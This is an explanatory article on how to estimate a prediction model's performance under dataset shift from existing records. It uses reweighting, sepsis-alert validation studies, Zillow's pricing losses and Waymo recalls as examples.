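# Assessing the safety of machine learning in healthcare, transport and finance before collecting new data

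## What it means to assess a model before collecting new data

A prediction model is a formula that takes facts about a case and returns a forecast, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, the path that a nearby car will follow, or the chance that a borrower will default. In machine learning, a computer fits the formula to past cases. Developers then test the finished model on evaluation data, recorded cases with known outcomes. A good score on these data does not guarantee a good score elsewhere, because hospitals, roads and economies vary from place to place and change over time. A dataset shift, or shift for short, is any difference between the population or conditions behind the evaluation data and those in which the model is used.

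The direct way to learn whether a shift harms a model is to collect cases from the new setting (the hospital, road network, market or period in which someone plans to use the model) and retest the model on them. This takes time and money, and is sometimes impossible. An evaluator can instead use existing records to estimate how the model would perform if conditions changed in a specified way.

### A model that relies on a doctor's decision

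*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses the running example of a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a certain laboratory test, and the result if there is one. The order is informative even without a result, because doctors tend to order a test when they already suspect something. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common tests at two Boston hospitals and found that for 233 of them, whether the test was ordered was significantly associated with three-year survival. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

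A model will usually score better if it can use test orders as inputs. But those orders reflect the habits of doctors at one hospital, and doctors at another may order tests differently.

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Doctors at the first hospital order a test for 110 patients, 80 of them sick and 30 healthy. Doctors at the second order it for 230, 90 of them sick and 140 healthy. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) reports these testing rates, 11% and 23%, for two hospitals with similar patients; the other figures are illustrative. A crude model that diagnoses the disease in every patient with a test order, and in nobody else, is wrong about 50 patients at the first hospital (30 false alarms and 20 missed cases). At the second it is wrong about 150 (140 false alarms and 10 missed cases),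 even though the disease is equally common there, because the doctors have a lower threshold for testing.

Real models have more inputs and fail less starkly, but the same dependence appears in real records. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) gave models for intensive care patients extra inputs describing when and how often staff took measurements. These inputs improved predictions for later patients at the same institution. They did not clearly help for 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, and they made predictions slightly worse when Pike gave each hospital equal weight. Models fitted to the many-hospital data did gain from such inputs, even when tested at the original institution. Pike suggests that measurement patterns may carry over only when the training data cover enough different ways of measuring.

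### Loss, error rate, AUROC and calibration

A loss is a number that scores how wrong a single prediction is. To tell whether a model got worse, an evaluator compares its expected loss before and after the change. If *X* is the inputs, *Y* the true outcome and *M*(*X*) the model's prediction, the expected loss is E[ℓ(*Y*, *M*(*X*))], which the evaluator estimates by averaging the loss over the evaluation data. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this average is the error rate, which is 5% for the crude model at the first hospital and 15% at the second. A model that diagnosed nobody would have an error rate of 10% at both hospitals, so the crude model does worse at the second hospital than diagnosing nobody would.

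The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The crude model's AUROC barely changes, from 0.88 to 0.87, because a sick patient is still much more likely than a healthy one to have a test order.

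Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and in this example it is poor at the second hospital. At the first hospital, 80 of the 110 tested patients are sick, so a developer would give a tested patient a 73% probability of being sick. At the second, only 90 of 230, or 39%, are sick. An evaluator who looked only at the AUROC would miss this difference. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that when a clinical model performs worse than expected on new data, its calibration is more likely to worsen than its ability to rank patients.

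### Why the usual tests do not reveal the problem

The simplest check is to hold some records back, fit the model to the rest and score it on those held back. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the records into k groups, fits a temporary model to all but one, scores it on the group left out, and repeats this for each group. The bootstrap draws random samples from the records with replacement, so some records appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The developer refits the model on each sample, measures how much better it scores there than on the original records, and subtracts the average difference from the original model's score.

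All three guard against overfitting, which is when a model fits accidental details of its training data. Collins and colleagues class them as internal validation because they estimate performance for the population the development data came from. They also object to the common habit of calling a randomly held-out portion "independent", since it comes from the same source as the rest of the data.

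At the first hospital, all three checks would put the crude model's error rate near 5%, because every group and every sample comes from that hospital, where doctors test about 11% of patients. The rate in a random draw of 1,000 records typically differs from 11% by about one percentage point. A draw in which 23% had the test would be about twelve standard deviations away, and no realistic amount of resampling would produce one.

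If existing records span several hospitals, the developer can run a better check by leaving out one whole hospital at a time and testing the model on it. This reveals only the differences among those hospitals. External validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a setting that was not used to build it, addresses the move to a new setting but requires new data. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria argue that even then, a user can conclude little from the score if nobody can say how the other setting differs.

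### A changed mix and a changed relationship

One of the two basic kinds of shift is a changed mix of cases, which statisticians call covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs, P(*X*), changes while the chance of each outcome given the inputs, P(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. For example, a hospital may begin to serve older patients, or a car may meet junction layouts that were rare on its test roads. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of wages rising across the economy, so that a lender's applicants report higher incomes than before. Average loss can rise even though the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed, because the cases that have become common may be those on which the model was always weak.

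In a changed relationship, P(*Y* | *X*) itself changes, so the same inputs lead to different outcomes than before. The best-known medical example, described in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019), involves patients with pneumonia. Those who also had asthma were more likely to go straight to intensive care, and fewer of them died, so a model fitted to their records gave asthma patients a lower risk of death. If a hospital used that model to decide whom to admit, asthma patients might no longer receive the intensive care that had kept their death rate low. Drivers in India and China make more sideways manoeuvres, such as weaving and sudden lane changes, than drivers in the United States and Singapore, according to *StylePredict* (2020), so the same traffic scene can develop differently. In lending, a sudden economic downturn can make borrowers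 with the same income and debts default more often.

The test-order example is of the second kind, a changed relationship, because patients with a test order had a 73% chance of disease at one hospital and 39% at the other. But the classification depends on which variables the model has. If the records also gave the doctor's reason for each order, routine screening or suspicion of disease, much of the changed relationship might turn out to be a changed mix, with more screening at the second hospital. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) suggests that missing variables like this one are why changed relationships are more common in tables of records, whereas a changed mix is more common in image data, where people label the same kind of picture consistently. This is a problem for medicine and lending, which rely largely on tables, because changed relationships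 are much harder to detect from old data.

### The proposal of 2021

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria proposed using only the evaluation data to estimate a model's performance under hypothetical shifts. The evaluator treats the model as finished, as an outside reviewer would. They had in mind the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical uses of machine learning and funded the work. The evaluator states which part of the process behind the data may change and which part must stay the same, then estimates the model's expected loss under that change. For example, the way doctors order a test may change while the patients and their diseases stay the same. Their own estimator looks for the most harmful change of a given size.

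The two hospitals show why this is possible. The first hospital's records contain both healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who did not, but in different proportions from the second hospital's. If each of the 30 tested healthy patients counts as 4.67 patients and each of the 20 untested sick patients counts as half a patient, with smaller corrections for everyone else, the errors add up to 140 plus 10 in 1,000, which is the second hospital's 15% error rate. This calculation uses no records from the second hospital, but it depends on a correct guess about how testing would change.

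Such recounting cannot create cases that nobody recorded. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria give the example of an evaluator who has data only from an emergency department and wants to know how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. They conclude that healthcare, transportation and finance need this kind of assessment, but their only test on real data uses models that diagnose sepsis, and they do not demonstrate the method for driving or lending.

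Assessment is closely related to three other tasks. The first is training a more robust model. A developer could drop everything to do with the test and predict from age alone. Changes in testing would then not affect the model, but it would be much less useful. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria show that this trade-off is general, and that models built to withstand large shifts can do worse on average than models that exploit unstable patterns. Deciding whether the protection is worth the loss in performance requires evaluation, because it depends on how large a shift to expect and how much harm it would do. Evaluation is also needed because robust training does not always help in practice. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites several studies in which such techniques brought little or no improvement across hospitals or years.

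Another approach is to adapt a model to a known new setting. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with a driving model trained on data from Boston, which reached its goal in 42% of simulated Singapore scenes. They let it practise in a simulator they built from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, and its success rate rose above 90%. Adaptation produces a different model, which somebody then has to evaluate. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria recommend adaptation wherever possible, and intend their own method for future settings from which no samples exist.

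Finally, monitoring can catch a shift that nobody anticipated, but it begins after release, when the model is already in use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) covers monitoring when the true outcomes are not yet known.

### How much the evaluator knows about the new setting

Evaluators differ most in what they know about the place where the model will be used. The table lists their situations from least information to most and applies each to the crude model, whose true error rate at the second hospital is 15%.

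| What the evaluator has from the second hospital | Error rate the evaluator would arrive at | What the evaluator must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% if the stated change happens to be the true one, otherwise some other figure | The kind and size of the change |
| Published summary figures: 10% of patients have the disease and 23% get the test | Between 13% and 33% | That the published figures are accurate |
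| Inputs without outcomes: who got the test, but no diagnoses | 8% | That a test order signals the same risk as before, which is false here |
| Full labelled data | 15% | That later patients will resemble these |

With no information, the assessment depends entirely on the evaluator's judgement of which changes are plausible. Thams and colleagues point out that if the evaluator sets no limit on these changes, the worst change in test ordering is one in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The crude model would then be wrong about every patient, and the finding would be useless.

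Summary figures narrow the range but don't show which patients get the 230 tests. The model makes 130 errors if all 100 sick patients are among those tested, and 330 if none are. If an evaluator assumes that the second hospital tests at least as many of its sick patients as the first, the range narrows to between 13% and 17%.

In the third row, the evaluator has a record for every patient and still gets the worst answer. The 8% comes from applying the first hospital's risks to the second hospital's patients, which would be right if only the mix of patients had changed but is wrong if the relationship has changed. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) develop an estimator for this situation and state that the assumption of a stable relationship can't be tested directly with the available data. They also address old records that lack outcomes for some people, which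 is common in lending because a bank learns who repays only among the borrowers it approved.

An evaluator who has full labelled data is again doing external validation. Collins and colleagues caution that performance will still vary between places and periods, so no such test can prove a model permanently valid.

The choice of method depends on what information the evaluator has about the new setting. An evaluator with no data from it can reweight recorded cases to match a specified change, or search for the changes that would do the most harm. With published figures about a specific site, the evaluator can predict how the model will perform there. With inputs from the site but no outcomes, they can estimate how it will perform on the actual people or roads. Evaluators use simulation and economic scenarios for cases missing from the records, such as a road situation that no logged drive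 contains or a recession deeper than any in a lender's files.

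## What failures cost and what new data cost

Whether to collect new data depends on how much harm or financial loss a failure would cause, how much the data would cost, and whether existing records could reveal the problem for less. Healthcare, finance and transport each have a well-documented failure that can help in weighing these factors.

### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software serves about half of patients in the United States, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had built the model on about 405,000 hospital encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested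 the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

Across 38,455 hospital stays, Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all patients, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 patients with sepsis triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time, and the alerts could most plausibly have helped this group. The study did not estimate how many patients came to harm.

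The move to another hospital explains only part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing.

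A later check used only records that the hospital already had. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes how researchers took the model's existing scores for 77,000 patients and varied the cut-off time. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 with only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, the same dependence as in the test-order example.

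Epic could have made this comparison before release without data from Michigan, using the times of test orders in the records it already had from its three systems, so the criticism does not rest on hindsight.

The variation between hospitals would have been harder to foresee. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's average AUROC at 0.65 and lists results from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in one study. In that study, the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic could have tested its model separately on cancer patients in its own data, but cancer was not an obvious group to choose before the nine-hospital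 result was known.

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each health system can fit to its own past patients before use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had fitted it this way. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the study supported Epic's figures.

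False alarms remained common enough that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours. One system needed an alert threshold of 14 to detect 60% of cases, and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could get very different results. Clinicians could see the alerts, which may have affected who received the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. This weakness in the study is hard to avoid once a model is in use.

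Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under one definition, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the revised model's accuracy may therefore still come from doctors' suspicions, although Wong, Currey and colleagues found a much smaller drop in a similar comparison. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the revised model and more than 100 still had the original.

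### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses directly from owners in 2018 through its Zillow Offers programme. It repaired the houses and resold them, usually within months, so it had to forecast each house's resale price. House prices rose unusually fast in the first half of 2021. Growth then slowed, and Zillow found that it had paid more for many houses than it now expected to sell them for.

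On 2 November 2021 the company told investors it would close the programme. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter, forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million for the fourth, and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, but the size of the loss also depended on how many houses the company chose to buy. It bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had raised offers that year to buy more houses and catch up with a competitor. A shortage of repair workers also delayed resales, so Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead.

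Homeowners tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse offers that are too low. A company can therefore overpay on average for the houses it buys, even if its pricing model's errors average zero over all houses. It can check for this in its own files by comparing the model's errors on accepted offers with its errors on houses in general.

Zillow could also have used existing data to estimate how much it would lose if the market turned. It could have run its model as of past dates, including dates during the crash that began in 2007, and compared the forecasts with later sales. A company that holds 10,000 houses worth $400,000 each loses $200 million if its forecasts are 5% too high. These tests would not have predicted that growth would slow in the summer of 2021, so it would be hindsight to say that Zillow should have known the date.

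### A robotaxi on a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied driverless car from Waymo, Google's sister company, drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph speed limit during extreme weather in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt. According to a letter from the US road safety regulator, reported in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car, but still let it drive into standing water on faster roads.

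Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and that regulators estimated all of them had the defect. On the day of the incident, the company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Its San Antonio service was still suspended in May.

The software's rule was to slow down and carry on, which is reasonable for a shallow puddle but was wrong for the conditions after the weather changed. If Waymo had recordings of its cars doing this, searching them for drives through standing water could have drawn attention to the rule before a car reached deep water. But somebody would first have had to think of floods on fast roads, which is much easier after what happened in San Antonio.

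A second recall, in June, concerned Waymo cars driving into closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports at least 13 such occasions, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. This recall is harder to excuse as a surprise, because the company's own driving records contained the evidence after the first few occasions. Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving the month before the recall.

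### What an external validation requires

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) divides an external validation into five steps: obtaining a suitable dataset, making predictions, measuring performance, judging clinical usefulness and reporting the results. Much of the expense is in obtaining the dataset. It must contain a reliable outcome and the value that each of the model's inputs had when the model would make its prediction. For example, if surgeons are to consult a model before operating, an evaluator cannot test it with measurements taken during the operation.

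Using an existing database is cheaper than running a new study, but the database may not cover the people the model will be used for. UK Biobank, a large British research database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so testing a model on it gives little evidence of how well the model works for anyone older or younger.

Inputs and outcomes may also sit in separate records. A hospital has a patient's blood results, but a death after discharge may appear only in a national register, and linking the two requires permission. Even then, the categories may not match. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (Ning, Volovici and colleagues, 2023) describes a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. When researchers tested it on Asian data, the two registries' categories for the location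 of the arrest did not correspond exactly.

The evaluator also has to wait for outcomes. Testing a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years requires patients diagnosed at least five years ago. Newer patients would better reflect current treatment, but their outcomes are not yet known.

The Mass General Brigham test shows roughly how much work is involved, even for an outcome that usually appears within hours or days. The hospitals' ethics board had to approve the study, though it waived individual consent. Staff matched the model's inputs to local records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. They ran it with its output hidden from March to August 2024, and the results were published in April 2026. The hospitals would have known the results sooner, and they had the advantage of a single record system.

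The necessary number of patients depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, set out the standard formulas. One concerns the ratio of observed to expected cases, O/E. The expected number is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities, so a ratio of 1 means that the predictions are right on average. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is

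SE = √[(1 − φ) / (*N*φ)],

where *N* is the number of patients and φ is the share who have the outcome.

Suppose a hospital where 10% of patients have a disease wants to know this ratio to within about 10%, with 95% confidence. Then 1.96 × the standard error (SE) must equal log 1.1, or 0.0953, so the SE must be 0.0486. The hospital therefore needs 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.0486²), or about 3,800 patients, of whom about 380 will have the disease. If it sees 1,000 patients a year, with and without the disease, this will take almost four years.

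Evaluating a model takes more patients when the outcome is rarer. At the four health systems that tested the revised sepsis model, between 2.2% and 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis. The same precision would take about 5,500 encounters at the highest rate and 18,800 at the lowest. An evaluator would need about ten times as many patients in total to get the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of patients.

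Estimating the AUROC precisely usually takes fewer patients. If 10% of patients are sick and the AUROC is near 0.8, about 840 patients are enough for a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.85. But an evaluator who wants precise estimates of every measure must use the largest sample size that any of them requires.

A serious failure can be detected in much less than four years. In the earlier example of the two hospitals, suppose a model gives tested patients a 73% probability of disease and untested patients 2%, the rates at the first hospital. For 1,000 patients at the second hospital, these probabilities add up to about 185 cases, but there are only 100, so O/E is 0.54. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.65, which is far from 1.

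For this reason Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest choosing the sample size by how much the study would improve decisions. The benefit of a study with *N* patients, after costs, is

*M* × EVSI(*N*) − *W* × *N*.

Here *M* is the number of times doctors will make the decision, and EVSI(*N*) is the expected improvement per decision from having the study's results. *W* is the cost of recruiting one more patient, in the same units as the improvement. The best *N* maximizes this expression. In their example, a model predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Choosing the sample size by EVSI required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

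Collecting more validation patients cannot remove all uncertainty about a model's performance. Some of it arises because the model would have been different if its developers had used data from other patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) separates this uncertainty from that due to a small validation sample. In the paper's case study, uncertainty from the development data accounted for 12% of the total in one measure of prediction error, but 78% in the calibration slope, which indicates whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious. For the calibration slope, building a more reliable model would therefore help more than collecting more validation patients.

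### How hospitals test the tools they buy

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every health system check the sepsis model on its own patients, but many have limited means to do so. In May and June 2026, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and KLAS Research, a healthcare technology research firm, interviewed 27 American healthcare leaders. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports that 93% said their organisations had deployed AI tools from outside suppliers, and 92% of those organisations evaluated them. Only 44% of leaders reported a dedicated testing environment, and 11 of the 27 named shortages of money, staff, time or skills as a main obstacle to their AI plans.

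The sample has only 27 leaders, so even if the researchers had chosen them at random, the true share with a testing environment could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 63%. The 92% is also less reassuring than it looks, because some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fits the staff's workflow, while others meant tracking its accuracy, bias and safety over time. The most widely deployed tools were for writing clinical notes, so a hospital could count as evaluating its AI without having tested a model that predicts disease.

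### Data that nobody can collect

A lender might want to know how its model would perform if borrowers spent more and saved less. The most direct test would be to make some borrowers spend more and see who defaulted, but no one is allowed to do that to test a loan model. A hospital may want to know how a sepsis model performs when doctors order fewer blood cultures, but it cannot withhold cultures from patients who need them.

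Using a model can prevent anyone from recording the outcome. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Using a model can also rule out the cleanest comparison between two versions of it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model without showing clinicians the scores, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care.

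Other data do not exist yet. In the spring of 2021, Zillow could not have bought data on that autumn's house prices. Because some events are rare, proving a vehicle safe through test driving alone could take hundreds of millions of miles, which would be impractical even with a large fleet. A company can flood a test track, but its engineers choose the depth of the water, the speed of the car and the traffic around it, and they may leave out the combination that causes the next accident.

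## Stating a hypothetical change and reweighting recorded cases to match it

A worry such as "this model may fail at other hospitals" is too vague to test until an evaluator states which part of the process that produced the records would change, and how.

### Deciding what may change

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria sort the recorded variables, including the outcome, into three groups. The immutable variables, *Z*, keep the distribution they have in the records. The mutable variables, *W*, may become more or less common among cases with the same *Z*. The remaining variables, *V*, depend on *Z* and *W* in the same way as before. The probability of any case is then a product of three factors:

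P(*V* | *W*, *Z*) × P(*W* | *Z*) × P(*Z*).

To state a shift, the evaluator replaces P(*W* | *Z*) with a new distribution, Q(*W* | *Z*), and leaves the other two factors alone.

In the test-order example, *Z* contains the patient's age, medical history and true disease status, *W* is whether the doctor orders the test, and *V* is the result. The evaluator changes how often doctors test each kind of patient. The patients stay the same, and so does the distribution of results among tested patients of each kind.

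When a doctor orders a test, the patient is already sick or healthy, and a change in ordering cannot alter that. The disease can therefore be in *Z*, even though the doctor does not yet know whether the patient has it. Anything that the order can affect, such as the test result, must stay out of *Z*.

The table applies the same division to other worries. These examples are illustrative, and an evaluator would usually need more variables.

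| Worry | *Z*, which stays fixed | *W*, which changes | *V*, which follows as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors elsewhere order the test more freely | Age, medical history, disease | Whether the doctor orders the test | Test result |
| Patients elsewhere are older and have more illnesses | Nothing | Age, medical history | Disease, test order, test result |
| Borrowers start to spend more of their income | Age, job, income | Monthly spending | Whether they repay |
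| A car meets rain more often | Type of road, time of day | Weather | How other drivers behave |

Either hospital change could increase testing, since older patients often need more tests, but the two describe different hospitals. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria show the difference with a real diagnostic model. When they searched for a harmful shift and let all the model's inputs vary, the patients' age distribution changed greatly. When they let only test ordering vary, it stayed the same. An evaluator studying the effect of doctors' testing habits would learn little from a calculation that also changes the mix of patients.

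Testing habits sometimes change while the patients stay much the same. In October 2015, the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, began requiring hospitals to report whether they followed certain steps for sepsis, including measuring lactate in the blood. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. Doctors measured lactate within 24 hours of arrival for 55.1% of these patients in late 2013 and 76.7% in late 2017. The patients' characteristics and severity of illness were generally similar before and after the rule.

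Rhee and colleagues left lactate out of their definition of suspected sepsis because more lactate testing would otherwise have changed who met it. An evaluator has the same reason to keep *W* and its effects out of *Z*.

### Calculating the reweighted estimate

The evaluator wants the expected loss after the change but has records only from before it. If ℓ is the loss on a case, then

expected loss after the change = Σ ℓ × P(*V* | *W*, *Z*) × Q(*W* | *Z*) × P(*Z*),

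where the sum runs over every possible kind of case. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(*W* | *Z*) gives

expected loss after the change = Σ [Q(*W* | *Z*) / P(*W* | *Z*)] × ℓ × P(*V* | *W*, *Z*) × P(*W* | *Z*) × P(*Z*).

The last three factors multiply to give the original distribution, so the expression is the average of a weight times the loss over the old population. The weight is the new probability of what the doctor did for that patient, divided by the old probability. To estimate the average, the evaluator multiplies each recorded loss by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of cases.

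The unchanged factors cancel out of the weight, so the evaluator does not need to work out how a disease produces test results. Thams and colleagues add that the calculation needs nothing from the model except its loss on each case. An outside reviewer with those losses and the relevant patient records could therefore do it without access to the model.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its doctors test 11% of them. A model is wrong about 20% of the tested patients and 5% of the untested patients, so its overall error rate is 0.11 × 20% + 0.89 × 5% = 6.65%. An evaluator wants to know what would happen if doctors tested 23%. *Z* is empty for now to keep the arithmetic simple, so every tested patient gets the same weight.

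Each tested patient gets a weight of 0.23 / 0.11 = 2.09, and each untested patient gets 0.77 / 0.89 = 0.865. The new error rate is 0.23 × 20% + 0.77 × 5% = 8.45%.

This estimate is less precise than an ordinary average over 1,000 patients, because 110 tested patients now stand in for 230. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

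If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of cases. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,147, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,147, or about 872. The table shows what happens as the stated change gets larger.

| Share of patients tested | Weight of a tested patient | Weight of an untested patient | Estimated error rate | Effective sample size |
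|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (as recorded) | 1 | 1 | 6.65% | 1,000 |
| 23% | 2.09 | 0.865 | 8.45% | 872 |
| 50% | 4.55 | 0.562 | 12.5% | 392 |
| 90% | 8.18 | 0.112 | 18.5% | 136 |

At 90%, the estimate depends almost entirely on the 110 tested patients. A 95% confidence interval would extend nearly seven percentage points either side of 18.5%, compared with about two either side of 8.45%.

Reweighting to match a realistic change in a single decision can reduce the effective sample size only modestly. For a rise like the one in lactate testing, from 55.1% to 76.7%, the effective sample size would be about 84% of the number of patients, again assuming every tested patient has the same weight.

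Changes in the patient mix can reduce the effective sample size much more. If age follows a normal distribution and the new setting's patients are older on average by one standard deviation, the effective sample size falls to about 37% of the original. If they are older by two standard deviations, it falls to about 2%, or 18 out of 1,000 patients.

Thams and colleagues tested reweighting on artificial images of faces, where they could check its estimates against new images generated under the changed conditions. Their model classified the gender of each face, and the changes affected how often features such as baldness and lipstick appeared in different groups. Across 100 simulations, accuracy fell from 91.2% to an average of 87.4%, and the reweighted estimates averaged 86.3%. Another method had already chosen these shifts, and reweighting was much less reliable when the researchers also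 used it to search for the worst shift.

### Which patients get the additional tests

The calculation for 23% testing assumes that the newly tested patients resemble those doctors already tested, but doctors do not choose patients at random. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who received anaesthetic services and found that those with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. If doctors test more people, many of the additional patients may therefore be healthier than those already tested.

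In the earlier example of two hospitals, reweighting with *Z* empty estimates the crude model's error rate at the second hospital as 8%, but the true rate is 15%. The calculation assumes that 73% of the 120 additional patients tested there are sick, the same share as among the patients tested at the first hospital. In fact, only 10 of those 120 patients are sick.

Including the disease in *Z* corrects this. The evaluator now changes the testing rate separately for the sick, from 80% to 90%, and for the healthy, from 3.3% to 15.6%. A tested sick patient gets a weight of 90 / 80 = 1.125 and an untested one gets 10 / 20 = 0.5. A tested healthy patient gets 140 / 30 = 4.67 and an untested one gets 760 / 870 = 0.87. The estimate is then the correct 15%. The effective sample size is about 700, but all 140 estimated false alarms come from 30 records, so a few unusual patients among those 30 could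 greatly change a real model's estimate.

The second hospital's overall testing rate would not have been enough to calculate these weights. *RESPECT-ED* examined 7,077 scans for blood clots in the lungs at 15 emergency departments in Australasia. The share of scans that found a clot ranged from 9.3% to 25.3% across departments and was not correlated with a department's scanning rate. So that rate may be a poor guide to which patients a department scans.

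Disease status alone may not be enough either. Suppose the first hospital's doctors left 20 sick patients untested because their symptoms were mild. If another hospital tests such patients, their results may be closer to normal than those of other sick patients, and a model that uses the results may miss their disease. To allow for this, *Z* must also include whatever doctors use to decide whom to test, such as symptoms, vital signs and the patient's history.

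An evaluator can sometimes infer from the records why a doctor ordered a test. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospital staff routinely collect blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the daily round. A test at another time may mean that the patient has worrying symptoms. The evaluator could therefore divide *W* into routine morning tests, tests at other times and no test, and increase only the routine tests.

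When *Z* contains too many variables for a simple table of testing rates, the evaluator fits a second model to estimate each patient's probability of having the test. Any error in this model carries over into the weights. The evaluator can check for problems by comparing the patients before and after reweighting. If only testing has changed, age, disease and everything else in *Z* should have the same distribution as before. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a guide to related methods for comparing treatments, recommends revising the model that produced the weights, checking overlap and considering a narrower population if there is a large imbalance after weighting.

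The evaluator also has to state a new probability of testing for each kind of patient. Thams and colleagues add a number, δ, to the log-odds of testing, which is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the patient's original probability of being tested. This multiplies the odds and always keeps the new probability below 100%, whereas doubling a probability of 60% would give 120%. With δ = 0.88, a probability of 11% rises to 23%, and a probability of 60% rises to about 78%.

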